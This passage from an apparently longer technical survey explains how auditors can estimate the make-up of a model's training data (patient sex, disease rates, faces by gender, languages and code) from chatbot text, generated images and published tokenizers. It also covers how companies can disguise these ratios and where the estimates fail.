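The selected words help explain the difference. For models fine-tuned on whole dialogues, the words were clearly related to the patient's sex, such as "his", "daughter" and "prostate". For Llama-3 models fine-tuned only on the answers, they included "cigarette", "quit" and "nifedipine" (a drug for high blood pressure), all of which became rarer as the share of women rose. A plausible reason is that the doctors in ChatDoctor told men to stop smoking more often than they told women to. Such clues depend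 on the patients in the data, so auxiliary data from a clinic where women smoke as much as men would mislead the auditor. The experiment avoided this risk because the attacker and target used halves of the same collection that differed only in the share of women.

Knowing the base model also mattered. When Huang and colleagues attacked answers-only Llama-1 models with shadow models built on Llama-3, the error rose from about 7 points to about 20, the same as guessing 50% when the true rate is 30% or 70%. For models trained on whole dialogues, using the wrong base model made little difference. The researchers suggest that whole-dialogue training makes a model imitate the fine-tuning text so closely that the base model has little effect on its output, while a model trained only on answers still writes questions much as its base model would. The word-frequency attack is therefore unreliable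 for a closed model that was trained only on answers and whose maker doesn't name the base model. Counting also fails for models trained this way.

The attack requires little computation by the standards of language models. Fine-tuning on 6,500 dialogues took one and a half to three hours on two graphics processors, and generating 100,000 completions took two to five hours on one. For 35 shadow models and three prompts, the total is 300 to 750 processor-hours, which a university group or regulator could afford. Auditing companies with much larger base models and datasets in this way would require more computation.

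### Asking the chatbot

Huang and colleagues also asked the chatbots directly what percentage of the patients in the ChatDoctor dataset were female. Llama-3's answers were about as accurate as always guessing 50%, and Llama-1's were worse. Pythia produced no output. This is unsurprising, since a model can learn to write 30% of its patients as women without training on a sentence that states the figure.

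The method is occasionally very accurate for one condition but far off for others. The Llama-1 models' estimates for digestive disorders were within 0.2 points of the true 12.7%, and all three models trained in the same way produced the same estimate. The same models' estimates for mental disorders and childbirth were off by 8 or 9 points. An auditor who had tested only digestive disorders would have seen a precise, repeatable and correct estimate, and might have trusted the estimates for other conditions too.

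### Disease rates

For illnesses, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned on 50,000 dialogues and used only the counting attack, because they thought it was too hard to build matching auxiliary data for several illnesses at once. GPT-4o again supplied the labels, which matched a human check in 97% of a sample of 200. The results for Llama-3 were as follows.

| Main concern of the patient | True share | Share in the base model's text | Error, whole dialogues | Error, answers only |
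|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental disorder | 5.1% | 1.7% | 0.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Digestive disorder | 12.7% | 8.0% | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
| Childbirth, pregnancy or infertility | 10.6% | 0.3% | 4.6 points | 7.7 points |

Training only on the answers reduced the accuracy of the disease-rate estimates much less than that of the gender estimates. A doctor's answer to a patient with stomach pain is about the stomach, so the model still learns about the illness without being trained on the patient's words.

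Childbirth was the exception, with an error of 7.7 points on a true share of only 10.6%. If the error was an underestimate, as the base model's 0.3% suggests, the auditor would have reported about 3%. Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training has made models less likely to write about topics such as abortion. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-1 and Pythia were released without such training and also had errors of 6 to 8 points.

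The good results for the other two illnesses are also weaker evidence than they look. Every model learned from the same 50,000 dialogues, so the true shares never varied, and the experiment can't show whether the estimates would change if the shares did. For mental disorders, the count was off by 1.8 or 1.9 points on fine-tuned Pythia models and by 1.8 on Pythia before fine-tuning, so the auditor could have estimated that share just as well from the base model.

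A year later, Huang and colleagues tested a rarer property. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 3,000 medical calculations, of which 3%, 5% or 7% used a particular formula for kidney function. When the models were trained on the whole text, counting was off by 1.0 percentage points. Always guessing 5% would have been off by 1.3 points, so the attack gained very little. When they were trained only on the answers, counting was off by 20.8 points, because about a quarter of the generated calculations used the kidney formula. In early trials the models kept calculating body mass index, and Huang and colleagues had to forbid it in the prompt. Asking for "a medical value" evidently makes the models generate certain calculations often, largely regardless of how common they are in the training data.

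### Hiding a ratio on purpose

Companies can also interfere with the estimate. In 2026, Huang and colleagues used preference training to push the share of women among the invented patients towards a target of 50%. For Llama-1 models that had learned whole dialogues, this raised the counting attack's average error from 3.5 points to 17.4 with one form of preference training and to 13.6 with another.

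Before the change, the counts were an average of 14.3 points away from 50%, as expected when the true shares are 30%, 50% and 70%. Afterwards, they were about 4 points away, so an auditor would have concluded that nearly all of these models were trained on balanced data.

The finding that the medical answers kept their quality after the ratio was disguised relies on a poor measure, which compares the wording and meaning of the chatbot's replies with those of real doctors. The fine-tuned models scored 0.84 both before and after, but the untuned base model scored 0.85, so the measure barely distinguishes a specialised medical model from a general one. The medical calculations give better evidence. The untuned model got 17% of them right, while the fine-tuned models got 37% whether or not the ratio was disguised.

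The method can also shift more than one ratio at once. In another test, the chosen value was 5% for both mental and digestive disorders. The share of mental disorders was already close to 5%. The true share of digestive disorders was 12.7%, and the auditor's estimate of it fell to about 8% or 9%.

The disguise was incomplete, and the word-frequency attack still did clearly better than a constant guess on the whole-dialogue models. On prompts outside the preference training, the frequency of "her" in a model's output still tracked the true share of women almost as closely as before, with a correlation of 0.9. The link weakened for "his" and disappeared or reversed for "female". Wang, Lin and Fanti (2026), in *QuanText*, give a general reason why some traces survive. A fact such as a patient's sex correlates with many other features of a text, so changing only the fact leaves those clues in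 place.

New prompts also recovered part of the signal. On four prompts that the preference training hadn't used, the counting attack was off by 11.7 or 7.6 points on average, compared with 4.2 for models without the disguise. The attack was more accurate when the prompt set a scene, such as a patient walking into a clinic and describing the problem, than when it only rephrased the original greeting. An auditor should therefore vary both the form and the wording of the prompts, and treat large differences between the estimates as a warning. Huang and colleagues leave stronger attacks to future work. An obvious one would be to give the shadow models the same preference training as the target, if the company discloses it.

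For answers-only models, the disguise shifted the counting attack's estimate from the base model's ratio to 50%. Both were wrong, but 50% happened to be closer to the truth on average, so the attack's error fell from 18.1 points to about 15. The word-frequency attack's error rose from 10.0 points to 13.9 with one form of preference training and 28.8 with the other. With the disguise in place, neither attack was better than guessing the same number every time.

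A company that wants balanced output, like Company B in the earlier example, may produce the same effect without meaning to hide anything. Classifiers have a similar problem. *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (2026) describes a hospital's model for predicting sepsis, whose differences in accuracy between age and race groups reveal whether the training patients came from intensive care or the emergency department. If the hospital retrains the model to reduce those differences, it also weakens this evidence of where the patients came from.

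A company could also alter the data before training. In a method by Wang and colleagues, a language model rewrites each record so that the collection has a different mix of attributes, chosen at random from mixes close to the real one. They designed it for hospitals and others that want to share text without revealing the real mix, and it also protects models trained on the rewritten text. An auditor who correctly estimated the share of women in the rewritten text would still not know the share among the hospital's real patients.

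Huang and colleagues think the benefit to confidentiality outweighs the risk that companies will hide demographic biases that should be visible. A regulator that can demand access could ask for a copy of the model from before the preference training. On the ChatDoctor models, that would bring the counting attack's error back to 3.5 points if the company had trained on whole dialogues, but only to 18.1 points if it had trained on the answers alone.

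## The demographic make-up of image generators' training data

An earlier attack on image generators works like the one that counts patients in a chatbot's text. In *Property Inference Attacks Against GANs*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2021) generated thousands of faces with generative adversarial networks (GANs), then the most popular kind of image generator. They used a classifier to label each face as male or female, and took the share of men as their estimate for the training photographs.

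A GAN consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image, and the discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from training photographs. This training pushes the generator to match the ratio of men to women in the training data as well as to produce realistic faces. Suppose 30% of the training photographs show men and 70% show women, but the generator produces 50% of each. If the discriminator receives equal numbers of training and generated images, a male face comes from the training data with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5), or 38%, and a female face with probability 0.7/(0.7 + 0.5), or 58%. The discriminator can use that difference however lifelike the faces are, and the generator can only remove it by producing 30% men.

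These generators take no prompt, which makes auditing much easier because the auditor's wording can't steer the images toward one part of what the model learned. The random numbers they start from come from the same distribution in training and in use. A large batch of images therefore represents the whole training set.

Zhou and colleagues trained 40 GANs on photographs of celebrities, with men making up between 30% and 70% of each training set. Using 20,000 generated faces per model, they estimated the share of men with an average error of 2.4 percentage points. On a collection of Asian faces, they estimated the share of people aged 18 to 20, as opposed to those in their thirties, with an average error of 9.7 points. They mention race as a possible target but give no error figures for it.

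Age was harder partly because the age classifier was right only about 80% of the time, compared with over 95% for the gender classifiers. If a classifier is right with probability a for both groups, and the true share is r, the auditor will count

c = a·r + (1 − a)(1 − r).

With a = 0.8, a true share of 30% becomes 38% and a true share of 70% becomes 62%. Across the five shares that Zhou and colleagues used, this effect alone gives an average error of 4.8 percentage points, about half the error they measured.

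An unsuitable classifier can cause far larger errors. In one test, Zhou and colleagues used a ready-made gender classifier on a GAN trained on Asian faces, 30% of them male. It labelled 59% of the generated faces as male, so an auditor would have reported a male majority in data that were mostly female. Most of the error came from the classifier, which also labelled 56% of the real training photographs as male. Another ready-made classifier worked well on the same faces. An auditor should therefore test a classifier on labelled photographs of similar people before relying on its counts.

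Diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, have since become the dominant type of generator. In *PriSampler*, Hu and Pang (2023) repeated the counting attack on diffusion models trained on celebrity faces, again without prompts. Their estimates were off by 0 to 7 percentage points.

*Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a generator shifts the share of faces with a given attribute. It applied one classifier to both real and generated faces, so that most of the classifier's errors would cancel out. For clear-cut attributes, such as sex or eyeglasses, a large diffusion model's output differed from the data by 0.71 percentage points on average. For attributes that are a matter of degree, such as youth or smiling, the difference was 3.25 points. Many faces lie close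 to the line between "young" and "not young", so a slight change in appearance moves many of them across it. A GAN with similar image quality had clearly larger shifts, so high image quality doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate of the training data's make-up.

The owner can also falsify the count. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an owner could label the model's outputs and release only a selection with a different ratio. Hu and Pang built a tool that steers a diffusion model during generation, without retraining it, so that the counted share comes close to a value the owner chooses.

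### Whether any image of a kind was used

*Property Existence Inference against Generative Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addresses the narrower question of whether the training set contained any images of a certain kind, such as a particular car model or person. In the earlier game, the two candidate ratios would be zero and anything above zero.

The auditor needs a few example images of the kind in question and about 10,000 generated images. A separate network converts each image into a list of numbers, so that images of the same kind get similar lists. The auditor then measures how closely the generated images resemble each example and adds up the highest similarities, correcting for generated images that resemble almost everything. If the total exceeds a threshold set with shadow models, the auditor concludes that the training set contained images of that kind.

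Wang and colleagues report the AUC, which is the probability that a category present in the training data scores higher than an absent one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Across six generators trained on pictures of cars, the AUC for car models was 0.95 to 0.97, although each model accounted for at most 0.1% of the images. The AUC was 0.81 to 0.98 for the object classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection. For the identities of people in celebrity photos, it was 0.62 to 0.64, but rose above 0.74 with more example pictures.

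For an auditor, the detection rate at a chosen threshold matters more than the AUC. When Wang and colleagues allowed a false-alarm rate of 1%, they detected between 17% and 89% of the car models used in training, depending on the generator, but only 2% to 4% of the people. If one in ten of the people tested is in the data and the test detects 3% of them, only one alarm in four will be correct. The lack of an alarm is very weak evidence that a person is not in the data, since the test misses 97% of those who are.

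Wang and colleagues also tested whether Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model trained on billions of captioned pictures from the web, had learned from particular painters. They reached an AUC of 0.75, but the comparison was weak. They counted 100 painters as present in the data because the model imitated their styles well when given their names. They could not establish that any painter was absent from such a large collection, so they invented absent ones by restyling ordinary photographs as oil paintings and grouping the results by style. The test may therefore have detected the difference between real paintings and restyled photographs. It also gives no false positive rate for living artists whose work the company never used.

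### From captions to prompts

If an auditor asks a commercial image generator for "a photo of an engineer" and counts the women in the results, the count measures the model's response to that prompt, which may differ from the share of women in the training data. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) could measure this gap for Stable Diffusion because the model's training data are public.

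They chose 62 occupations and generated 500 images for each with each of four short prompts, such as "A portrait photo of a salesperson". For comparison, they drew 500 training images per occupation whose captions named it. If women make up G% of the generated images and T% of the training images, the apparent amplification of bias is

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|.

For engineers, women made up 25% of the training images and 10% of the generated ones, so A = 40 − 25 = 15 points. A averaged 12.57 points over all prompts and occupations, excluding occupations that leaned towards men in one set and women in the other. An auditor who used each occupation's share in the generated images as its training share would have been wrong by at least that much on average.

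Most of the gap came from the wording. Caption writers mention a person's sex more often when it is unusual for the job. Among the training images of mechanics, captions gave the sex for 68% of the women but only 30% of the men. In a set of 100 such images, 20 of women and 80 of men, the captions that don't mention sex would belong to about 6 women and 56 men, so women would make up about 10% of this group. A model that reproduces its data perfectly could therefore draw 10% women when a prompt says only "mechanic", even though women make up 20% of the mechanics in the training images.

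Seshadri and colleagues made the captions and prompts progressively more alike:

| Training captions used for comparison | Prompts | Apparent amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Any that name the occupation | Four short prompts | 12.57 |
| Only those without gender words | Four short prompts | 8.66 |
| Those most similar to the prompts | Four short prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar to the prompts and without gender words | Four short prompts | 4.35 |
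| Any that name the occupation | The captions themselves | 0.68 |
| Only those without gender words | The captions themselves | 2.05 |

Choosing better-matched captions removed about two thirds of the gap, and using the captions as prompts removed almost all of it. The figure of 0.68 understates the model's own exaggeration, because many captions state the person's sex and the model matched it 98% of the time. The 2.05 points for captions without gender words are a better measure.

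The results also varied between prompts that look interchangeable. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. The auditor of a closed model can't tell which prompt is closer to the company's captions without seeing them.

Even perfect estimates for every occupation would not reveal the overall share of women. That share is

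r = Σ w_c · r_c,

where r_c is the share of women among images with captions of type c, and w_c is the proportion of the data with such captions. Suppose two companies' models both draw 10% women for "engineer" and 90% for "nurse", exactly as in their data. If 80% of the first company's images show engineers and the rest show nurses, women make up 26% of its data. If the second company has the opposite mix, they make up 74%. Both models give the same answers to both prompts, because a prompt fixes the occupation and hides how common it was in training.

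Later work supports the finding that a large part of the bias comes from the data. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used classifiers to label almost 200 million people in a public collection closely related to Stable Diffusion's training set. They compared the share of women in images captioned with a word and in images generated from it, for a long list of roles and occupations. A straight line fitted to the results explained about 64% of the variation between words in the share of women in generated images. That relationship is strong but too loose for auditing a single occupation, because an auditor who used such a line to estimate the share in the training data from generated images would still have a typical error 60% as large as if they had guessed the average share for every word. The auditor would also need a model with known training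 data to fit the line.

For race, the results were inconclusive because too few of the relevant captions came with pictures of people who were not white. Race was also hard to label. The classifier found no clear sign of race or ethnicity for more than half of the people in the collection. When two human annotators labelled a sample, their agreement was only 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the classifier agreed with them about as well as they did with each other.

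### Generator settings and rewritten prompts

*How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model's bias also depends on how the operator runs it, whereas everything so far has treated bias as fixed once training ends. The researchers asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for a portrait of a lawyer and varied only the number of noise-removal steps. The share of images matching the male stereotype ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%, so the share of women fell by a factor of four, from 5.1% to 1.3%. Image quality stopped improving well before the share of women stopped falling, so an auditor can't tell from the pictures which setting the company uses.

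Another setting, guidance, controls how strongly an image follows its prompt. At each step, the program compares the model's prediction for the prompt with its prediction for no prompt, and exaggerates the difference by a factor w. If this carried through exactly to the finished images, each kind of image would appear in proportion to

p(image | prompt)^(1+w) / p(image)^w.

If men make up 70% of the lawyers a model has learned and 50% of people overall, then with w = 1 the weights are 0.49/0.5 = 0.98 for men and 0.09/0.5 = 0.18 for women, and 84% of the generated lawyers will be men. Real generators follow the formula only loosely, but Roos and colleagues found the same tendency in models they had trained on data with a known bias. The images were less biased than the data at low guidance and more biased at high guidance. Guidance therefore distorts a ratio much as a low temperature does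 in a language model, and users of a closed product rarely know the guidance value.

Companies can also change the prompt. Many recent systems pass the user's words through a language model, which interprets or expands them according to hidden instructions called a system prompt. *Aligned but Stereotypical* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) compared four open systems that do this with four that lack a language model, and found that those with one produced more skewed images of people. The eight systems differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that the language model is the cause. Within single systems, however, deleting the default system prompt made gendered words much rarer in the system's internal version of a neutral request. Park and colleagues then had the language model write a new system prompt for each request, asking for variety in whatever the user had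 left open. The people in the images became more varied, although the image generator and its training data had not changed.

Suppose 10% of a generator's images for the prompt "engineer" show women, and the company secretly adds the word "female" to 40% of the prompts that don't specify a sex. If the generator always draws a woman when the word is added, women will appear in 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 10% = 46% of the images. An auditor would see near balance and might conclude that the training data is balanced too.

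In July 2022 OpenAI announced a system-level technique that made DALL-E 2 show more diverse people when a prompt described a person without giving race or gender. Users soon suspected that it added words to their prompts, because requests for a person holding a sign sometimes produced signs that read "black" or "female". In February 2024 Google suspended the generation of people in its Gemini chatbot after it had drawn German soldiers of the Second World War as Black and Asian. Google explained that it had tuned the product to show a range of people and had not allowed for requests where a range was wrong. That description could cover rewritten prompts, further training or both. The soldier pictures were clearly not a guide to the make-up of Google's training data, but the effect of such tuning is harder to spot in pictures of engineers, and an auditor who counts them by race or gender could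 mistake it for a property of the data.

### What an auditor may report

An auditor with only text access can make a sound statement about the product, such as "In March, this service showed women in 460 of 1,000 images for the prompt 'a photo of an engineer'." The audit report should give the exact prompts, the date, and the classifier's error rates on labelled pictures. Such a finding matters whatever its cause, because users see these images.

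To draw conclusions about the training data of a generator without prompts, the auditor must know that the images are an unfiltered random sample and that the company has neither steered the output nor repeated some photographs more often than others in training. If these conditions hold and the classifier is well tested, experiments on celebrity faces suggest that an estimate of the share of men should be within a few percentage points of the truth. Estimates of age need a wider margin of error, and no comparable error figures exist for race.

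For a text-to-image product, the company would have to switch off prompt rewriting, disclose its generator settings and provide a sample of its training captions for the auditor to use as prompts. A company willing to do this could also supply the matching images, and the auditor could count the women in them. The auditor could then use the generated images instead to show how much the product increases or reduces the imbalance in its data.

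## Language and code shares read from published tokenizers

A company builds a language model's tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens, from a large sample of text before training the model. Unlike counts of invented patients or generated pictures, the tokenizer doesn't change with the prompt, the settings or later training. Some companies publish it even though they keep the model closed. Customers need it to work out whether a text is too long for the model and what a request will cost, as OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) explains. In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed that a published tokenizer reveals roughly how much of the text sample was in each language and how much was code.

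### Byte-pair encoding

Most language models use a tokenizer built by byte-pair encoding, which works as follows:

1. Split the sample into words, and each word into bytes. In English, a byte is one letter.
2. Count how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs within words.
3. Merge the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it occurs, and add this merge to a list.
4. Count again and repeat until the vocabulary reaches the planned size, which can be 200,000 tokens.

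If "t" followed by "h" is the most frequent pair, the first merge creates the token "th". A later merge may join "th" and "e" into "the". To divide a new text into tokens, the tokenizer applies the merges in their original order, so the published file normally contains the whole ordered list. This list shows which pair was most frequent in the sample at each step. For example, the 52nd merge in GPT-4o's list joins a semicolon to a line break, which is common in code and rare in prose.

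### From merges to shares

Suppose an auditor knows that a tokenizer was trained on only English and Spanish text, and wants to find the English share, α. The auditor counts letter pairs in a sample of each language. The invented figures below give occurrences per thousand pairs.

| Pair | English | Spanish | Place in the merge list |
|---|---|---|---|
| t + h | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| d + e | 10 | 40 | 2 |
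| i + n | 22 | 10 | 3 |
| l + a | 12 | 33 | 4 |

Assume that no other pair is frequent enough to matter. The four pairs share no letters, so merging one doesn't change the counts of the others. At each step the algorithm chose the most frequent pair in the real mixture, which gives three useful inequalities:

- "th" came before "de", so 30α + 1(1 − α) ≥ 10α + 40(1 − α), and α is at least 66.1%.
- "de" came before "in", so 10α + 40(1 − α) ≥ 22α + 10(1 − α), and α is at most 71.4%.
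- "in" came before "la", so 22α + 10(1 − α) ≥ 12α + 33(1 − α), and α is at least 69.7%.

English therefore made up between 69.7% and 71.4% of the text. These bounds come from only four merges, while a real tokenizer has tens of thousands, each chosen over many rival pairs.

In general, let αᵢ be the share of category i, and cᵢ(p) the frequency of pair p in the auditor's sample of that category after the first t − 1 merges. If the tokenizer's next merge was mₜ, then

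Σ αᵢ cᵢ(mₜ) ≥ Σ αᵢ cᵢ(p) for every other pair p.

The auditor's samples are never identical to the company's data, so some inequalities will conflict. If the Spanish sample above had 38 occurrences of "la" instead of 33, no value of α would satisfy all of them. Hayase and colleagues therefore add a non-negative allowance for each merge, vₜ, and for each rival pair, vₚ:

vₜ + vₚ + Σ αᵢ cᵢ(mₜ) ≥ Σ αᵢ cᵢ(p).

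They then look for the shares that need the smallest total allowance. This is a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that software can solve exactly. In the example with 38 occurrences, the answer would be 71.4%.

### Tests on known mixtures

Hayase and colleagues trained 100 tokenizers for each type of mixture, each on 10 gigabytes of text with randomly chosen shares. They took the pair counts from separate samples of up to one gigabyte per category. The table shows their results converted to typical errors in percentage points.

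| Mixture | Error | Error of random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 natural languages | 0.02 | 20 |
| 112 natural languages | 0.01 | 1.2 |
| 5 programming languages | 0.06 | 20 |
| Web pages, books, Wikipedia, academic papers and code | 1.3 | 20 |

The errors for languages are far smaller than those of any other method described so far. A simpler approach, which assigns each token to the language where it is most common and then counts tokens, was off by about 9 points on five languages. Books and web pages share most of their vocabulary and differ only slightly in how often each pair occurs, so they are harder to separate than French and German.

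These results depend on the auditor's samples coming from the same source as the tokenizer's training data. When Hayase and colleagues trained tokenizers on web pages in ten languages but took the pair counts from Wikipedia, the error rose from 0.015 points to 1.7 points. Tokenizers that start from characters instead of bytes, such as those of the first Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, were also harder to audit. Their error on ten languages was 0.9 points even with matching samples. Languages with many different characters have lower counts for each pair, so their merges come later in the list, and the test used only the first 3,000.

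For a commercial tokenizer, an auditor has to guess what kind of web pages, books and code the company collected, so a margin of error of one or two points is more realistic than a few hundredths. Even that assumes the auditor has included every important category.

### What the commercial tokenizers showed

Hayase and colleagues applied the method to ten commercial tokenizers, using 116 categories: 111 languages other than English, four kinds of English text, and code. These are some of the estimates, in percent.

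| Tokenizer | English text | Other languages | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 34.2 | 3.2 | 62.6 |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 38.8 | 3.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma | 45.7 | 28.4 | 25.9 |
| GPT-4o | 28.2 | 39.0 | 32.8 |
| Mistral Nemo | 35.1 | 46.6 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3, added merges only | 21.3 | 48.5 | 30.2 |

The estimates agreed with what companies had disclosed about languages. OpenAI had filtered GPT-2's data to keep only English. Meta had named the 20 languages in the Wikipedia portion of the first Llama's data, and those languages and code made up an estimated 95.7% of the total, with no Chinese, Arabic or Hindi. The five languages that Mistral said its early models could handle were the top five in the estimate for its tokenizer.

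In the Llama 3 row, the 48.5% and 30.2% describe only the text that Meta used to extend the tokenizer. Meta copied the first 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's tokenizer and added 27,744 of its own, and Hayase and colleagues analysed only the added merges. Meta reported that just over 5% of Llama 3's pretraining data was high-quality text in languages other than English, so an auditor who treated the 48.5% as the pretraining share would have overestimated it by a factor of about nine.

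The estimates for kinds of English text are less convincing. For the first Llama, the method estimated 23% books and 11% web pages, whereas Meta reported about 4.5% books and 82% web pages in the pretraining data. Hayase and colleagues suggest that Meta built the tokenizer from a different mixture with more books, because books use a more standard vocabulary. That is possible, but they also estimated between 7% and 26% books for all ten tokenizers, including 15% for GPT-2, whose makers had not deliberately included any. Unexpectedly high book shares in tokenizers from six different developers could equally come from a bias in the method, and nobody outside the companies can tell which explanation is right.

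### Why the evidence is unusually strong

An auditor can use this method without access to the model. Anyone can download the tokenizer file and repeat the analysis on ordinary processors. The hardest commercial tokenizers took up to a day to solve.

The method also avoids most of the guesswork about training. An auditor doesn't know how a company fine-tuned its chatbot, but the way byte-pair encoding turns pair counts into merges is publicly known. The main unknown is how the company split the text into words beforehand, and Hayase and colleagues could usually infer the important rules from the tokens. Fine-tuning, preference training and hidden instructions don't change the merge list. An auditor can also check that the published tokenizer is the one in use by comparing its token counts with those on the bill.

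A company also can't easily disguise the merge list after training the model. Reordering the merges changes how the tokenizer divides words, so the model receives sequences unlike those it learned from. In *Train It and Forget It*, Sawada and Goyal (2025) shuffled the merges for Alibaba's open model Qwen-2-7B-Instruct. A score for how closely its writing resembled human text fell from 0.90 to 0.25.

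They also found a way for a company to withhold the evidence. A program can read each word from left to right, always taking the longest token in the vocabulary that fits, instead of applying merges. This barely affected the model's performance, and it requires only the vocabulary, so the company could keep the merge list private. The company would also have to scramble the token numbers, because tokenizers usually number tokens in the order they were created, and Hayase and colleagues point out that this order is enough to reconstruct the merges.

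### What the shares describe

The estimates describe the text used to build the tokenizer, which can differ from the pretraining data even when both come from the same company. They are also shares of bytes, and a Hindi letter takes three bytes while an English letter takes one, so the same number of bytes holds a third as many letters in Hindi as in English.

Companies often repeat text in rarer languages so that the model sees more of it. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a common rule that evens out the languages' shares, as a high temperature evens out a chatbot's word probabilities. Multilingual models often use a temperature of T = 3.33. With two languages at 90% and 10%, this raises the smaller one to 34%. If a company built its tokenizer from text weighted this way, the method would correctly find 34%, but an auditor who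 took that as the share in the underlying collection would be off by 24 points. The estimates for GPT-4o include 0.8% Georgian and only 0.5% Italian, although Italian is far more common on the web. OpenAI may have given Georgian extra weight, or the estimates may be off.

Tokenizer reuse is an even bigger problem. OpenAI reused GPT-2's tokenizer for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5's for GPT-4. Its open-weight gpt-oss models use GPT-4o's tokenizer with some extra tokens for formatting chats. According to *Introducing gpt-oss*, OpenAI trained these models on mostly English text. But the method would again report 39% non-English text, because the merges are the same.

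An auditor with access to a model's weights can check which tokens appeared in its training data. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* finds that about 936 of gpt-oss's roughly 200,000 tokens probably never appeared there. These are reserved tokens and stray bytes, so nearly all the foreign-language tokens did appear, but this doesn't show how often.

The auditor also has to supply the categories. The shares must add up to 100%, so the method assigns text from a missing category to the others. Hayase and colleagues tested this by leaving out between 1 and 50 of the 112 languages. The estimates for the remaining languages got worse as the omitted share grew, but they were still much more accurate than random guessing.

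The method reveals little about demographic skew. The 2.3% share of Portuguese in GPT-4o's tokenizer data doesn't show how much of the text came from Brazil or Portugal, or how much was by or about women. An auditor could in principle use "text about women" and "text about men" as categories, but the two have nearly the same vocabulary, and Hayase and colleagues did not test any such categories. The results are more useful for showing that a language is almost absent. If a company advertises a model for Hindi speakers and its new tokenizer contains no trace of Hindi, the auditor has good reason to ask about the training data.

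### Rare tokens as evidence of particular sources

Later research has mostly used tokenizers for membership inference on whole datasets. The merge order helps little with this, because one website hardly affects how often common pairs occur. Rare tokens are more informative. For example, OpenAI's tokenizers contain "davidjl", part of a Reddit user's name, which is unlikely to have entered the vocabulary without text from Reddit.

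Tong, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, tested this idea on 4,133 websites. They built tokenizers from a random half of the sites and then tried to identify which sites they had used. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, their best method found 34.6% of the included sites while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. This method compared the tokenizer's rare tokens with those of 96 shadow tokenizers. Comparing merge orders instead did no better than chance. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, achieved higher overall accuracy with at most 20 shadow tokenizers. They also found that removing rare tokens from a large vocabulary did not fully hide which sites the tokenizer was built from.

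Estimating a share from rare tokens is more speculative. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) uses a few telltale tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary to estimate how much of its Chinese training data came from polluted web pages. The paper acknowledges that the true figure for GPT-4o is not known, so the estimate cannot be compared with it.

### Estimating pretraining shares from generated text

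An auditor who wants the pretraining mixture itself can try to infer it from what the model writes. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Data Proportion Detection for Optimized Data Management for Large Language Models*, propose three steps:

1. Have the model write a large number of texts from a blank start, at temperature 1.
2. Use a classifier to sort the texts into categories such as web pages, code and books. This gives the output shares γᵢ.
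3. Correct for the difference between output shares and training shares αⱼ with a "data mixing law", a formula fitted to earlier training runs.

The law predicts the model's average loss on category i as

Lᵢ ≈ cᵢ + kᵢ exp(Σ tᵢⱼ αⱼ),

where the sum runs over all categories j, and c, k and t are constants. Liang and colleagues set γᵢ equal to exp(−Lᵢ) and solve for the training shares.

The derivation has a weak point. If Lᵢ is the loss on a whole text, exp(−Lᵢ) is roughly the probability of one typical text in the category, while the output share is the combined probability of all the texts in it. A model would have a very low loss on a small collection of nearly identical software licences because each one is easy to predict, yet it might seldom write one. Fitting the constants also requires many pretraining runs.

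Liang and colleagues had no constants for the model they tested, MAP-NEO 7B, so they skipped the third step and used the output shares directly. The model's developers have published its data mixture. The estimates from 100,000 generated texts were about right for general web pages and code, the two largest categories, and wrong for the others. The classifier was a little over 90% accurate. Misfiling even a few percent of the web pages as, say, academic papers can double the apparent share of a category that makes up only 3% of the data.

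*Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) reports better results from the same basic approach, without a correction. Mansour and Heckel prompted two small open models with one random token at a time and classified 2,048 texts from each. One model was trained on four sources and the other on seven, in known proportions. The estimates were close for most sources. The main error was between Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and C4, a filtered selection from it. For the four-source model, the classifier assigned almost no texts to two of the three sources left out of training, but it mistook some Common Crawl pages for C4, the third.

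Both tests used base models, which have not been trained as assistants, and classifiers trained on the actual pretraining sources. The auditor of a closed product usually has neither. When Mansour and Heckel gave a single token to chat models such as GPT-4o, they got replies like "Hello, how can I help you?", which contain no information about the balance of books and code in the training data. In their survey, Chen and colleagues compare this approach with the tokenizer method and consider both still significantly limited in accuracy and practical use.

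### Which closed models still have a public tokenizer

OpenAI still distributes its tokenizers through an open-source library, Shantanu Jain's *tiktoken 0.14.0* (August 2026). Documentation for a related library, *tiktoken-rs 0.11.0*, lists the same tokenizer for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5 and the GPT-5 series. An auditor would get identical estimates of language and code shares for all of them, however much OpenAI had changed the training data between models. The list does not include GPT-6, so anyone auditing that model would first have to find out which tokenizer it uses.

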